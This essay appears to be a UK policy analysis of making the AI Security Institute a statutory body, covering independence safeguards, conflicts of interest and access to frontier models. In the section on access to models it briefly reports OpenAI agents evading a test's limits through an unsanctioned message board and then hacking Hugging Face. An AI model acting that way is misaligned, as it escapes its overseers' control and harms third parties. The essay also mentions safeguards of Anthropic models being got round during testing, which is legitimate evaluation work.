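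Kyle added the plan for AISI at a Financial Times conference in November 2024. Tech Monitor reported that he wanted a bill to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to move AISI out of his department as an arm's-length body. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, a repost of the newspaper's report, quotes him as saying AISI would gain "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens".

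The plan required little new of companies. Kyle told MPs in December that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing than they had already accepted (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). The main change would have been that companies could no longer withdraw from those conditions.

Ministers made the promise most firmly in January 2025, when the government said in a reply to the Commons science committee that it would put AISI on a statutory footing. Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, summarises the purpose as strengthening AISI's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers and in coordinating international work on AI safety. So the government was planning both a statutory body whose central work it still described as voluntary and a bill to make the testing agreements compulsory. It did not explain how the two would fit together.

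The same month, the UK government said in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body" and gave spring 2025 as the timetable for that part of the plan. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the plan, had asked only that the government keep supporting AISI and help it grow, so the proposal for a statute came from ministers. But these announcements left open who would appoint AISI's head, how it would be funded and whether a minister could direct it. Those details determine how independent of government a statutory body is.

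Ministers then stopped mentioning the promise in their answers. When an MP asked in March 2025 about giving AISI regulatory powers, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government was still refining its proposals for legislation, would consult "in due course" and was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute. The reply repeated Clifford's original request but did not mention the statutory body. By July she was pointing to existing regulators instead. In October, when asked in the Lords about binding functions for AISI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra spoke of its commitment to scientific research. The King's Speech of May 2026 announced 37 bills, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, but no plans for further regulation of AI.

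Kyle's deadline may not have passed, because reports of it differ. Tech Monitor reported that he would present the bill in the current parliamentary session, which ended in spring 2026, but the Financial Times reported that he had promised it in the current parliament, which can run until 2029. Burnham's government has not taken up the commitment. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the government declined to back a private member's bill from Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was exploring narrower measures. A month later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to parliament, Narayan (2026) set out possible changes to a cybersecurity bill and a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. He praised AISI's independent testing but did not propose changing its legal status.

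Tying AISI's legal status to a wider AI bill probably caused much of the delay, because the status had to wait for binding rules on AI companies, which are contentious. Parliament could have dealt with it in a short separate bill, as it had a few years earlier for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. The ARIA act stops ministers from using their power to dissolve the agency during its first ten years.

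### What a statute would add

AISI's record gives only moderate support to the usual first argument for a statute, which is permanence. Without one, AISI has lasted through three prime ministers and the break-up of its parent department, and Narayan puts its technical staff at more than a hundred. But ministers did change its purpose. If a statute had listed bias and free speech among AISI's functions, Kyle would have had to ask parliament before dropping them from its work. The statute would also have kept the listed functions intact through the 2026 reorganisation, because British acts usually give duties to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department.

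The protection an act gives depends on how much of it parliament writes. Lord Holmes's bill for an AI Authority, as reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024* (2024), would require a minister to create the authority "by regulations". Regulations are rules that a minister makes under an act, and parliament can accept or reject them but hardly ever amends them. The bill lists the authority's functions, but a minister would write much of the rest and could usually change it later by making new regulations. ControlAI's proposal for an "independent AI regulator under" DSIT, a department that no longer exists, could describe anything from Ofcom to an executive agency.

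The case for legal powers is stronger. In June 2026 a member of the Lords said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch, and that Anthropic had released "the model" regardless. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the peer's demand for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. The power the peer wants would have to come from an act of Parliament, because AISI cannot acquire it by agreement or ministerial announcement.

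But the act need not move AISI. Parliament could give the power to a minister, and AISI's staff could use it in the minister's name. British courts have accepted that arrangement since a 1943 case about an official who requisitioned a factory, and the EU's AI Office works in much the same way. A government can therefore choose a body's powers separately from its distance from ministers. The drawback of keeping both the testers and the powers under a minister is that a company unhappy with an order would know to lobby that minister.

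The factory inspectorate of 1833 offers a good historical argument for a statute. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them, and that the inspectorate began with just four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used this history to show that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. But it also shows why such institutions need legal powers, since the four inspectors could enter a mill because the Factory Act of 1833 gave them the right to. AISI has at least 100 experts but no right of entry.

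### What AISI would give up

Speed is the most obvious advantage of staying inside government. AISI went from a new taskforce to an institute in about seven months. ARIA took almost two years from its announcement in February 2021 to its formal launch in January 2023, and most of that time went on passing an act and then setting up the new body. A country with no AI institute therefore has a good reason to begin with a unit in a department. Speed is a weak reason for Britain to keep its unit there, because AISI could go on testing while parliament debated. The Office for Nuclear Regulation is a precedent for moving out later. It started in 2011 as an agency within the Health and Safety Executive, without a statute of its own, and became a separate statutory body in 2014.

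The present arrangement helps hiring less than people often assume. The law normally requires departments to recruit civil servants on merit through open competition, and civil service pay is far below what AI companies offer. AISI has still recruited well, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical people into government for less than they could earn elsewhere. Some of that success depended on flexible use of the rules and on political backing, both of which a later government could withdraw. ARIA's staff are outside the civil service, and it has paid some of them well above civil service rates. But most arm's-length bodies still need approval for very high salaries, so if an act for AISI were meant partly to help it hire, the act would have to address pay explicitly.

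Access to secrets is a more serious concern, because AISI relies on the defence and intelligence agencies for the knowledge behind some of its tests. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, described AISI as working alongside the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advised AISI on securing its tests after last summer's incident. The Cabinet Office has long housed the officials who assess intelligence for the prime minister, so the move brought AISI closer to them. A separate body would have to replace some of this easy contact with written agreements, and people share less when they have to consult an agreement first.

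A body that handles secrets can still be set up by statute. The Office for Nuclear Regulation oversees security at civil nuclear sites, so it handles classified material and its staff hold security clearances. GCHQ itself has operated under an act since 1994. The intelligence agencies need to know who has clearance and what will happen to their information, and an act can set rules on both that are as strict as a department's.

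Ministers also value being able to change AISI's work quickly, with good reason. In September 2026 Narayan reported £115 million for two new programmes, one on biological risks from AI and one to build a government team that can respond when AI agents cause an incident. AISI is now helping to plan that response, which was not among its listed functions in 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, and accept that widening its remit to do so would take a political decision. A narrow statute could require a new bill for each such change. A better one would state AISI's purpose broadly and let ministers add functions by regulation, but require an act of Parliament to remove one. AISI could then take on new work as quickly as it does now, but ministers could no longer remove its functions by announcement.

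Closeness to ministers also helped AISI when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from it, a dispute that ended after 17 days. Narayan told parliament that the government had lobbied the companies and the US administration during that time, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the king in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. No statutory body could have arranged that by itself. A government would have much the same interest in helping a statutory AISI, since it would still want the test results, but ministers may work less hard for a body if they can't take credit for its successes.

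On balance, Britain would do best to pass a short act covering only AISI and leave the rules for companies to a separate bill. Either a non-ministerial department or a statutory arm's-length body would work. A non-ministerial department would keep AISI's staff in the civil service, which makes it simpler to share secrets and move people between departments, while an arm's-length body would have more freedom over pay. A body answering to parliament would be too far from ministers, because AISI has to advise them within hours in emergencies such as an AI agent attacking a hospital. An executive agency would be quick to create but would change very little, because a minister could close it without asking parliament.

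## Protecting the body's judgement from pressure

An act of parliament can stop ministers from closing a body or changing its functions by announcement, but it does much less to stop them influencing the body's conclusions. Ministers usually choose its head, decide whether that person stays, and set its budget. They may also control whom it hires and when it publishes. AI companies can influence it too, chiefly by offering jobs and shares to the few people who understand frontier models.

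### Appointing, renewing and removing the head

An independent AISI might get a statute roughly like that of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Under the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, the CMA's chair serves for up to five years, and the business secretary can remove the chair only for incapacity, misbehaviour or failure to carry out their duties. These terms are close to the international norm. The *Regulatory Agencies Report* (2009), which draws on a survey of 175 regulators in 88 countries, describes a typical head who serves a renewable five-year term and whom the government can dismiss only for reasons unrelated to the regulator's decisions.

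Marcus Bokkerink became the CMA's chair in 2022 and left in January 2025, with about half his term to run. According to the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair*, ministers forced him out because the CMA had not convinced them it was focused enough on economic growth. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was in Davos looking for investors that week, and government sources told the BBC they wanted to send a signal.

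Formally, though, he resigned, and the government's statement in UK Parliament's *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) says only that the business secretary had accepted his resignation. But Reeves told her Davos audience that he had a "different strategic approach", according to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025). A difference over strategy is not one of the three grounds for removal, but ministers never had to rely on them. A chair can refuse to resign, but few people want to run a public body against the wishes of the government that funds it. The act also lets the minister award compensation to a departing chair in "special circumstances" and decide the amount, which could make a resignation easier to obtain.

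Ministers immediately replaced him with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business. Gurr held the interim post for 13 months before ministers gave him a five-year term in February 2026, according to Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*. An interim head who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid displeasing the minister who will decide who gets it.

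An act for AISI could close much of this gap. If a head left early, both the head and the minister would have to publish their reasons within two weeks. A deputy chosen by the board would take over, and ministers would have six months to complete an open competition. A minister who forced out a head would then face publicity and could not immediately appoint a successor. But a government would also find it harder to remove a head who was merely bad at the job, and AISI could spend months under a caretaker during a crisis.

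American law now offers much less protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without giving a cause. The ABA Journal notes that the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in Trump v. Slaughter that this limit was unconstitutional.

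The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the Supreme Court's reasoning. The majority held that the constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will any officer who exercises it. It counted making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive power, and overruled a 1935 precedent on which dozens of commissions had relied. On the same day the court upheld protection from at-will removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The three dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

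Congress therefore probably could not protect the leaders of a future American AI regulator from dismissal by the president. It is less clear whether it could protect the leaders of a body that only tested models and gave advice, because the court declined to define the limits of executive power. Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. Such rules make it harder for one party to control an agency, but they can also stop it from working. For example, a president could disable an AI regulator that needs a quorum by leaving its seats empty.

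Parliament faces no such limit and could protect AISI's head as firmly as it liked. It should pay as much attention to how the head is appointed. In 2021 ministers favoured Paul Dacre, a former newspaper editor, as chair of Ofcom, but an interview panel judged him unsuitable. Ministers reran the competition so that he could reapply, and he eventually withdrew. An act could require ministers to choose from the panel's list and to let parliament hold a hearing before the appointment. But ministers may stop listening to a head they did not want, which would be a serious problem for a body that exists partly to advise them.

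Ministers can replace someone more quietly by not reappointing them when their term ends. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) looked at why the heads of European regulators leave, and most of their examples of political departures were of this kind. In one, the Labour government declined to reappoint the head of Britain's Office of Fair Trading in 2000. Some observers thought he had lost the job for refusing politically inspired demands for inquiries, while others thought he was not up to it. Outsiders can rarely tell which explanation is right in such cases.

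A single long term removes the incentive to please ministers in the hope of reappointment. Better Regulation's *Status and capacity* reproduces the rule for the Information Commissioner as it stood in 2024, which allowed one term of up to seven years and no second appointment. The CMA's act uses both single and renewable terms. The panel members who decide merger cases serve for up to eight years, and ministers can reappoint them only to finish a case. The chair and the board serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. The government's planned bill to give the board a role in merger decisions would therefore shift some of those decisions towards people who may want a minister to reappoint them. The drawbacks of a single term are that a good head has to leave when it ends, and that any head is likely to spend the last year thinking about the next job, quite possibly at an AI company.

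### Money and staff

Annual budgets put pressure on a body even if nobody mentions a particular decision. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has been frozen since 2012 at £17.1 million a year, which was then the minimum it needed to perform its legal duties. Its chair told parliament that the freeze amounted to a 35 per cent cut, Computer Weekly reported. A regulator that can't afford a court case will settle it or never bring it, even if ministers didn't intend the budget to influence its judgement.

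The usual safeguard is a multi-year budget, with the body publishing its own estimate of what it needs beside the sum it gets. This suits AISI only moderately well because its costs depend on the price of computing power and the number of models companies release, so a five-year budget could be badly wrong by the third year.

AISI could also be funded by a levy on the industry, which would make it less dependent on ministers but more dependent on the companies it tests. Ofcom runs largely on fees from the companies it regulates, but it collects from a great many, while AISI would rely on a handful, any of which could threaten to stop offering its models in Britain. If parliament wanted a levy, the Treasury should collect it and pay AISI a fixed sum, so that losing one company would not cut AISI's budget.

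A generous budget may not protect the body if the government controls its hiring. The CMA can appoint its own staff, but the Minister for the Civil Service, a post held by the prime minister, must approve their number and conditions of service. If parliament copied this clause into an act for AISI, the prime minister would control the staff numbers and pay of a body that might have to report bad news about the prime minister's own AI strategy.

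In January 2025, President Trump froze most hiring across the federal civilian workforce, including at the agency that houses the American AI institute, which shows how indiscriminately a government can use its power over recruitment. The freeze applied however an agency was funded, so funding the institute through a levy would not have protected it. An act for AISI could instead cap the total pay bill and let AISI decide how many people to employ, whom to hire and what to pay them. The Treasury would dislike this because other departments would soon ask for the same freedom, and some would lose staff to AISI.

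### Directions, priorities and publication

A minister can influence a body most bluntly by giving it directions. The closest British precedent for AI is the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom writes codes of practice on how online platforms can meet their safety duties, and the minister can direct it to change a draft. The government's first version of the law, in 2021, would have allowed this whenever a code did not reflect government policy. After objections, parliament limited most such directions to exceptional reasons of national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. Both Houses must approve a code changed under such a direction.

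This compromise is reasonable for codes, since writing them is a kind of law-making, but it would be a poor one for test results. Most frontier developers are American, so a minister who could give directions on grounds of foreign relations could justify interfering with almost any finding.

An act for AISI should therefore bar directions about how it runs a particular test, what it concludes and when it publishes. Ministers would still need to be able to give AISI work in an emergency, so the act could let them add a task, if they do so in writing and fund it, but not stop one. Even then, if ministers keep adding emergency tasks, AISI will have less time for the tests it would have chosen.

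Statements of strategic priorities, such as the CMA's "strategic steer", are milder because they are not binding. Gurr defended the system to the Business and Trade Committee in February 2026 (*Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority*, 2026). He said elected ministers should set the framework and independent experts should decide individual cases within it. Without a steer, a regulator has to set its own priorities, which nobody has voted for. He also said he had seen no interference in individual decisions.

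Outsiders will struggle to tell whether pressure has changed a regulator's decisions. The CMA blocked one merger in 2024, none in 2025 and one in the first weeks of 2026. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, was worried by the 2025 figure, and Gurr replied that some variation was to be expected with such small numbers. Both views were reasonable, because a regulator that had become more timid under pressure could produce the same figures as one that had seen fewer bad mergers. Ministers could limit themselves to one published statement of priorities for AISI per parliament, naming no company or model, and AISI could explain each year how it had taken the statement into account. The priorities would date quickly, however, because new AI risks can appear between elections.

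Clearance of publications matters more to AISI than to most bodies, because publishing is almost the only thing it can do when a company ignores it. In October 2019 parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, whose clearance it needed. He had not cleared it when parliament dissolved in November for an election. He did so the day after he won, and the report came out the following July, once a new committee had formed. A prime minister could delay the report without banning it, because the law let him check it for secrets and set no deadline.

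The CMA has a statutory right to publish reports on anything within its functions. AISI could have the same right, subject to a security check of ten working days. Officials from the intelligence agencies, not a minister's office, would do the check. They could remove dangerous details, such as instructions that would help someone make a weapon, but AISI would publish the rest on time and state that it had left something out. A reviewer hurrying to meet the deadline may miss something dangerous, so AISI could ask for a second ten days when a report covered biology or cyberattacks.

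### Do legal safeguards work?

Political scientists have tried to find out whether clauses like these make regulators more independent in practice. They began by measuring how much independence the law provides. In *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) asked 21 questions about each of 33 regulators in seven western European countries, covering electricity, telecommunications, financial markets, food safety and medicines. The questions fall into five groups: the head, the board, relations with government and parliament, money and organisation, and regulatory powers. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, and a regulator's index is the average of its five group averages.

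Gilardi asked why governments make regulators independent. One theory is that they do it to make their commitments credible, because investors won't build a power station if they expect the next minister to change the rules. His results partly fit the theory. Economic regulators had more formal independence than food or medicines regulators. Regulators had less formal independence in countries where many parties or institutions could block a change of policy, perhaps because policy there was already stable. Those two factors and their interaction accounted for nearly half the variation in formal independence. An AI safety body is closer to a food regulator than to an energy regulator, so a government that followed this pattern would give it rather weak protection.

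But the index measures only what is written down. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared how independent 16 western European regulators were in practice, using signs such as how often people moved between a regulator and politics, how far politicians influenced its budget and organisation, and whether parties shaped appointments. It used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how fully each case belongs to a category such as "independent in practice" and looks for the conditions that go with it. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The age of the agency, the number of actors able to block a policy change, and membership of European networks of regulators all mattered.

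*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compared formal independence with independence in practice for 16 regulators. Sweden's competition authority was more independent in practice than on paper, while the reverse was true of its financial regulator. Across the group, an extra 0.1 of formal independence went with an extra 0.037 of independence in practice, and formal independence explained 5 per cent of the variation in independence in practice. With so few cases, the margin of error was wide enough that the true link could be zero or quite strong.

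Hanretty and Koop used a larger sample, covering 87 regulators in 17 countries and the careers of their 321 chief executives. They could not observe pressure directly, so they inferred it from a combination of how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of government and how quickly chief executives turned over in general. They estimated the effect of formal independence while allowing for differences between countries.

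Legal safeguards helped modestly. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised independence in practice by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had roughly twice the effect. By this estimate, making Greece's financial regulator as independent as Germany's would require Greece to match Norway on the rule of law and also give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

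Even this modest result is somewhat fragile. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, so the link appears only after adjusting for other factors. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

The Bokkerink case also shows how much such a measure can miss. The CMA's chief executive kept her job when Bokkerink left as chair, so a study of chief executives would not have recorded his departure. A study of chairs would not have linked it to the new government, because he left about two weeks after the six-month window closed.

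The research gives reasons for both confidence and concern about Britain. The country has a strong rule of law, so ministers will mostly obey a statute once it exists. But a single party usually controls both the government and the Commons, so few people can stop ministers who want to change the statute or put pressure on the person in charge. Of the things that affect independence, the statute is the easiest to improve, because parliament could pass better clauses within a year, while ministers cannot change AISI's age or Britain's political system.

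### Scoring AISI

Gilardi's questions are a useful checklist for drafting an act, but many proposals for an AI body are too vague to score against them. The Open Rights Group, for example, wants a watchdog "independent from government and industry", according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). That leaves open who would appoint its head and for how long. The CMA's act specifies such details, so the table below compares today's AISI with an AISI under a similar act and an AISI under that act with some stronger clauses.

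AISI today scores close to zero on Gilardi's index. It gets 0.20 for the head's term of office because its first chair, Ian Hogarth, served three successive terms of 18 months, two months and ten months (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, 2025). Its only other points come from an oddity in the index, which gives full marks to a body with no formal duties to parliament. AISI has no such duties because no act mentions it.

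The CMA-style act scores 0.60 for a five-year term and 0.67 for limits on dismissal, with the same scores for the board. It also scores points for annual reports that need no approval, appeals that go to a tribunal instead of a minister, and some control over budget, organisation and staff. The stronger version adds a single seven-year term, appointments that both government and parliament must approve, a ban on holding other government posts, and a formal requirement that the body and its leaders be independent. AISI's role is limited to testing and advising in all three versions.

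| Group of questions | AISI today | CMA-style act | Stronger act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head: term, appointment, dismissal, other posts, renewal, independence required | (0.20 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 0.03 | (0.60 + 0 + 0.67 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 0.21 | (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.87 |
| Board: the same six questions | 0 (advisory board only) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Government and parliament: independence in law, duties to government, duties to parliament, who can overturn decisions | (0 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25 | (0 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.67) ÷ 4 = 0.50 | (1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.67) ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
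| Money and organisation: source of budget, control of budget, structure, staff | 0 | (0 + 0.33 + 1 + 0.50) ÷ 4 = 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Regulatory powers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Index: sum of the five scores ÷ 5 | 0.28 ÷ 5 = 0.06 | 1.38 ÷ 5 = 0.28 | 2.95 ÷ 5 = 0.59 |

Some of these scores are judgement calls, but changing any one of them would move the total by only a few hundredths. For comparison, Gilardi gave Britain's Food Standards Agency 0.41, its financial regulator 0.56 and its telecommunications regulator 0.74. The extra clauses add 0.31 to the score, more than the 0.22 gained by moving to a basic statute, and they require no extra money or new powers over companies.

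The total score is less informative than the separate answers. If the new AISI shared regulatory powers with another independent authority, its score would rise by 0.15, although ministers would have just as much control over it. Hanretty and Koop treat powers separately for that reason. They also dropped the question about duties to parliament because it did not fit with the other questions. Gilardi concedes that his equal weights are arbitrary, and some of his results look odd. The Medicines Control Agency was an executive agency that ministers could have closed without an act of Parliament, yet it scored 0.70, higher than the energy regulator.

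The index also leaves out several of AISI's main weaknesses. It does not cover clearance of publications or a company's freedom to refuse AISI a model, and the only pressure it covers is from politicians. Bokkerink's post would have scored the same 0.67 for protection from dismissal as the acts in the table.

### Pressure from companies

Gurr's appointment also raised concerns about this second kind of pressure. The CMA was considering whether Amazon's position in some markets called for special rules, and MPs asked how someone who had spent nine years there could lead the body that would decide. He answered that he had left more than five years earlier, had sold his shares when he became interim chair, and would follow the CMA's strict rules on conflicts. That is a fairly good answer for a regulator that covers the whole economy, because Amazon is only a small part of its work, but it would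 be weaker for AISI, where most of the work concerns a few frontier developers.

A harder case arose in September 2026, when Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), took a job at Anthropic leading its work with governments outside North America. Clifford had written the government's AI plan, and much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he meant to keep the ARIA post. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that the responsible department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards, including that Clifford would step back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise.

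Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest. In the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal, meaning that a person stands aside from particular decisions. The department should have answered that question before it approved the arrangement.

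Clifford resigned as ARIA chair five days after the announcement and three days after the letter. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor (Figueiredo, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, 2026), so the conflict of interest continued for another two months after he resigned.

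There is no public evidence that Clifford misused his position. The safeguards failed because outsiders had no way to check them. Board members disclose their personal shareholdings to ARIA, but ARIA's published *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) leaves them out. In January 2026 the same register listed Clifford as vice-chair of AISI's external advisory board. If he still held that seat in September, it was arguably the more awkward of his two roles, since AISI tests Anthropic's models. Onwurah did not ask about the AISI seat in her letter.

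AISI handled a similar problem better when it began. Hogarth was a technology investor with stakes in Anthropic and three other companies within the taskforce's scope. He sold three of the four stakes and gave up any personal gain from the last. The price was set at the shares' value in June 2023, when he took the job, so he could not profit from anything that happened to the companies afterwards. He also agreed not to share inside information and to stay out of relevant purchasing decisions. He kept his job at an investment firm but took no part in its decisions about companies that AISI might test. The terms were stricter about his own money than about his outside work, where they relied on him to keep what he knew from each job separate.

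People who leave the body present a different problem, because they may take inside information to a company. Rishi Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office as prime minister. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had not had access to inside information for 14 months, so what he knew was less likely to be current. Officials still could not show that all of it was out of date, and they put weight on his assurance that he would not advise on specific British policy. A tester's knowledge is narrower than a prime minister's but can be worth more to a company, since it may include the weaknesses of a rival's unreleased model.

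Workable rules for a body like AISI would treat its leaders more strictly than its technical staff:

- **Shares.** Nobody who leads AISI, sits on its board or runs a test may hold shares or options in a company it might test. Where a new recruit can't sell, the price is fixed on the joining date and any later gain goes to the Treasury.
- **Outside posts.** Nobody may work for a frontier developer and hold a post at AISI, including on an advisory board. Recusal can deal with narrower conflicts, such as a stake in one supplier.
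- **Former employers.** For 12 months after joining, a recruit may answer technical questions about a former employer but may not run tests of its models or sign off the results.
- **Disclosure.** AISI publishes the leaders' interests, including the names of companies in which they hold shares, and updates the list within a month of any change. Staff report serious job talks with an AI company immediately and stop work on that company and its rivals.
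- **Waiting periods.** Testers who have seen unreleased models wait six months before joining any frontier developer, and leaders wait 12. AISI pays them in the meantime and can end the wait early once the models they know about are public.

One objection is that such rules would drive away people AISI already struggles to attract. Many people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its vice-chair, also came from OpenAI. A ban on former company staff would have excluded both. Movement in the other direction also has benefits, because a tester who joins a company brings an understanding of what can go wrong.

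That is a good argument against bans and long unpaid waits, but it is weaker against the rules above, which let people come from companies and return to them. Paid leave isn't expensive by the standards of the field. If 15 testers on salaries of £120,000 left for AI companies each year, giving each of them six months' leave would cost £900,000, less than 1 per cent of what the government has promised for two new AI safety programmes. English courts are also more willing to enforce a waiting period if it is short and covers only what the employer needs to protect.

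The rule on shares would deter more people. A researcher who joins AISI from a fast-growing company might give up more in future gains than AISI could pay in a decade, and some good candidates will turn the job down. AISI could reasonably make exceptions for junior staff who work only on other companies' models, provided it published how many. It should make none for the head, who has to sign off findings about every company.

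## Obtaining information and access to models

Even if the law protects AISI's judgement, AISI can't assess a model it has no access to. Laws in the European Union and California already let authorities demand information from AI companies, and laws in New York and Illinois soon will. But these laws are new, and none of them covers everything a tester needs.

### What a tester needs to see, and when

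A tester needs the finished model several weeks before release. AISI has mostly got this by agreement, and for GPT-6 Astra it got more than a statute could easily have specified. A legal right would guarantee access by a set date and, at least formally, would cover companies that have never agreed to provide it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that foreign open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could become widely embedded in the British economy. AISI can download these models too, but only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

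Access to a model a few weeks before release can come too late, because companies try out new models internally first. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to the AI minister. A right of access that began four weeks before launch could easily start too late to cover a model at that stage, and under a voluntary arrangement AISI may not even know that an internal model exists. California's law requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, but it does not give the office a chance to test those models.

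AISI needs two versions of a model to test its safeguards. Testing the version that customers will get shows whether the filters work, and testing a version without filters shows how much harm someone could do after getting past them. Companies have a good reason to provide the customer version, since AISI finds weaknesses before criminals do and the companies can then fix them. They have more reason to withhold the unfiltered version, because testing it may produce alarming results, so a legal right to access would matter more for that version.

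Unlike outside testing, training and test records can show whether a model was trained on material resembling the tester's questions, which would inflate its score, and which results the company left out of its system card. Few companies will volunteer a bad result they have decided not to publish, so a legal power to obtain these records probably adds more than a legal power to obtain access to finished models.

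### How AISI lost access in autumn 2026

The American government had been taking more control of new models for months. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes testing agreements in May with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June President Trump signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. Later that month, OpenAI executives said the process did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

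The government also used compulsion that month. Anthropic revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a directive from the Commerce Department, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The department worried that users could bypass the models' guardrails, and access later returned, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). On 7 July the Commons science committee cited these restrictions as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology (eWeek, *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*). By mid-July the White House was dictating which companies could have new Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

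AISI lost its own access in September. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra, which AISI had tested. On 22 September, the day Trump met Burnham at the United Nations, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American agencies had tested them.

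Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. It came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared new models with partners, "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since earlier access allows earlier repairs, but less once the public can use the model. AISI could presumably open an ordinary account by then, but the filters would be on.

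On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, the gap between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, because 40 days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the report of the reversal.

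There is no sign that either company had fallen out with AISI. They apparently withheld models because their own government asked them to, and AISI could not have prevented that by being a better partner. The lobbying worked fairly quickly, but only because the US government was willing to change its mind.

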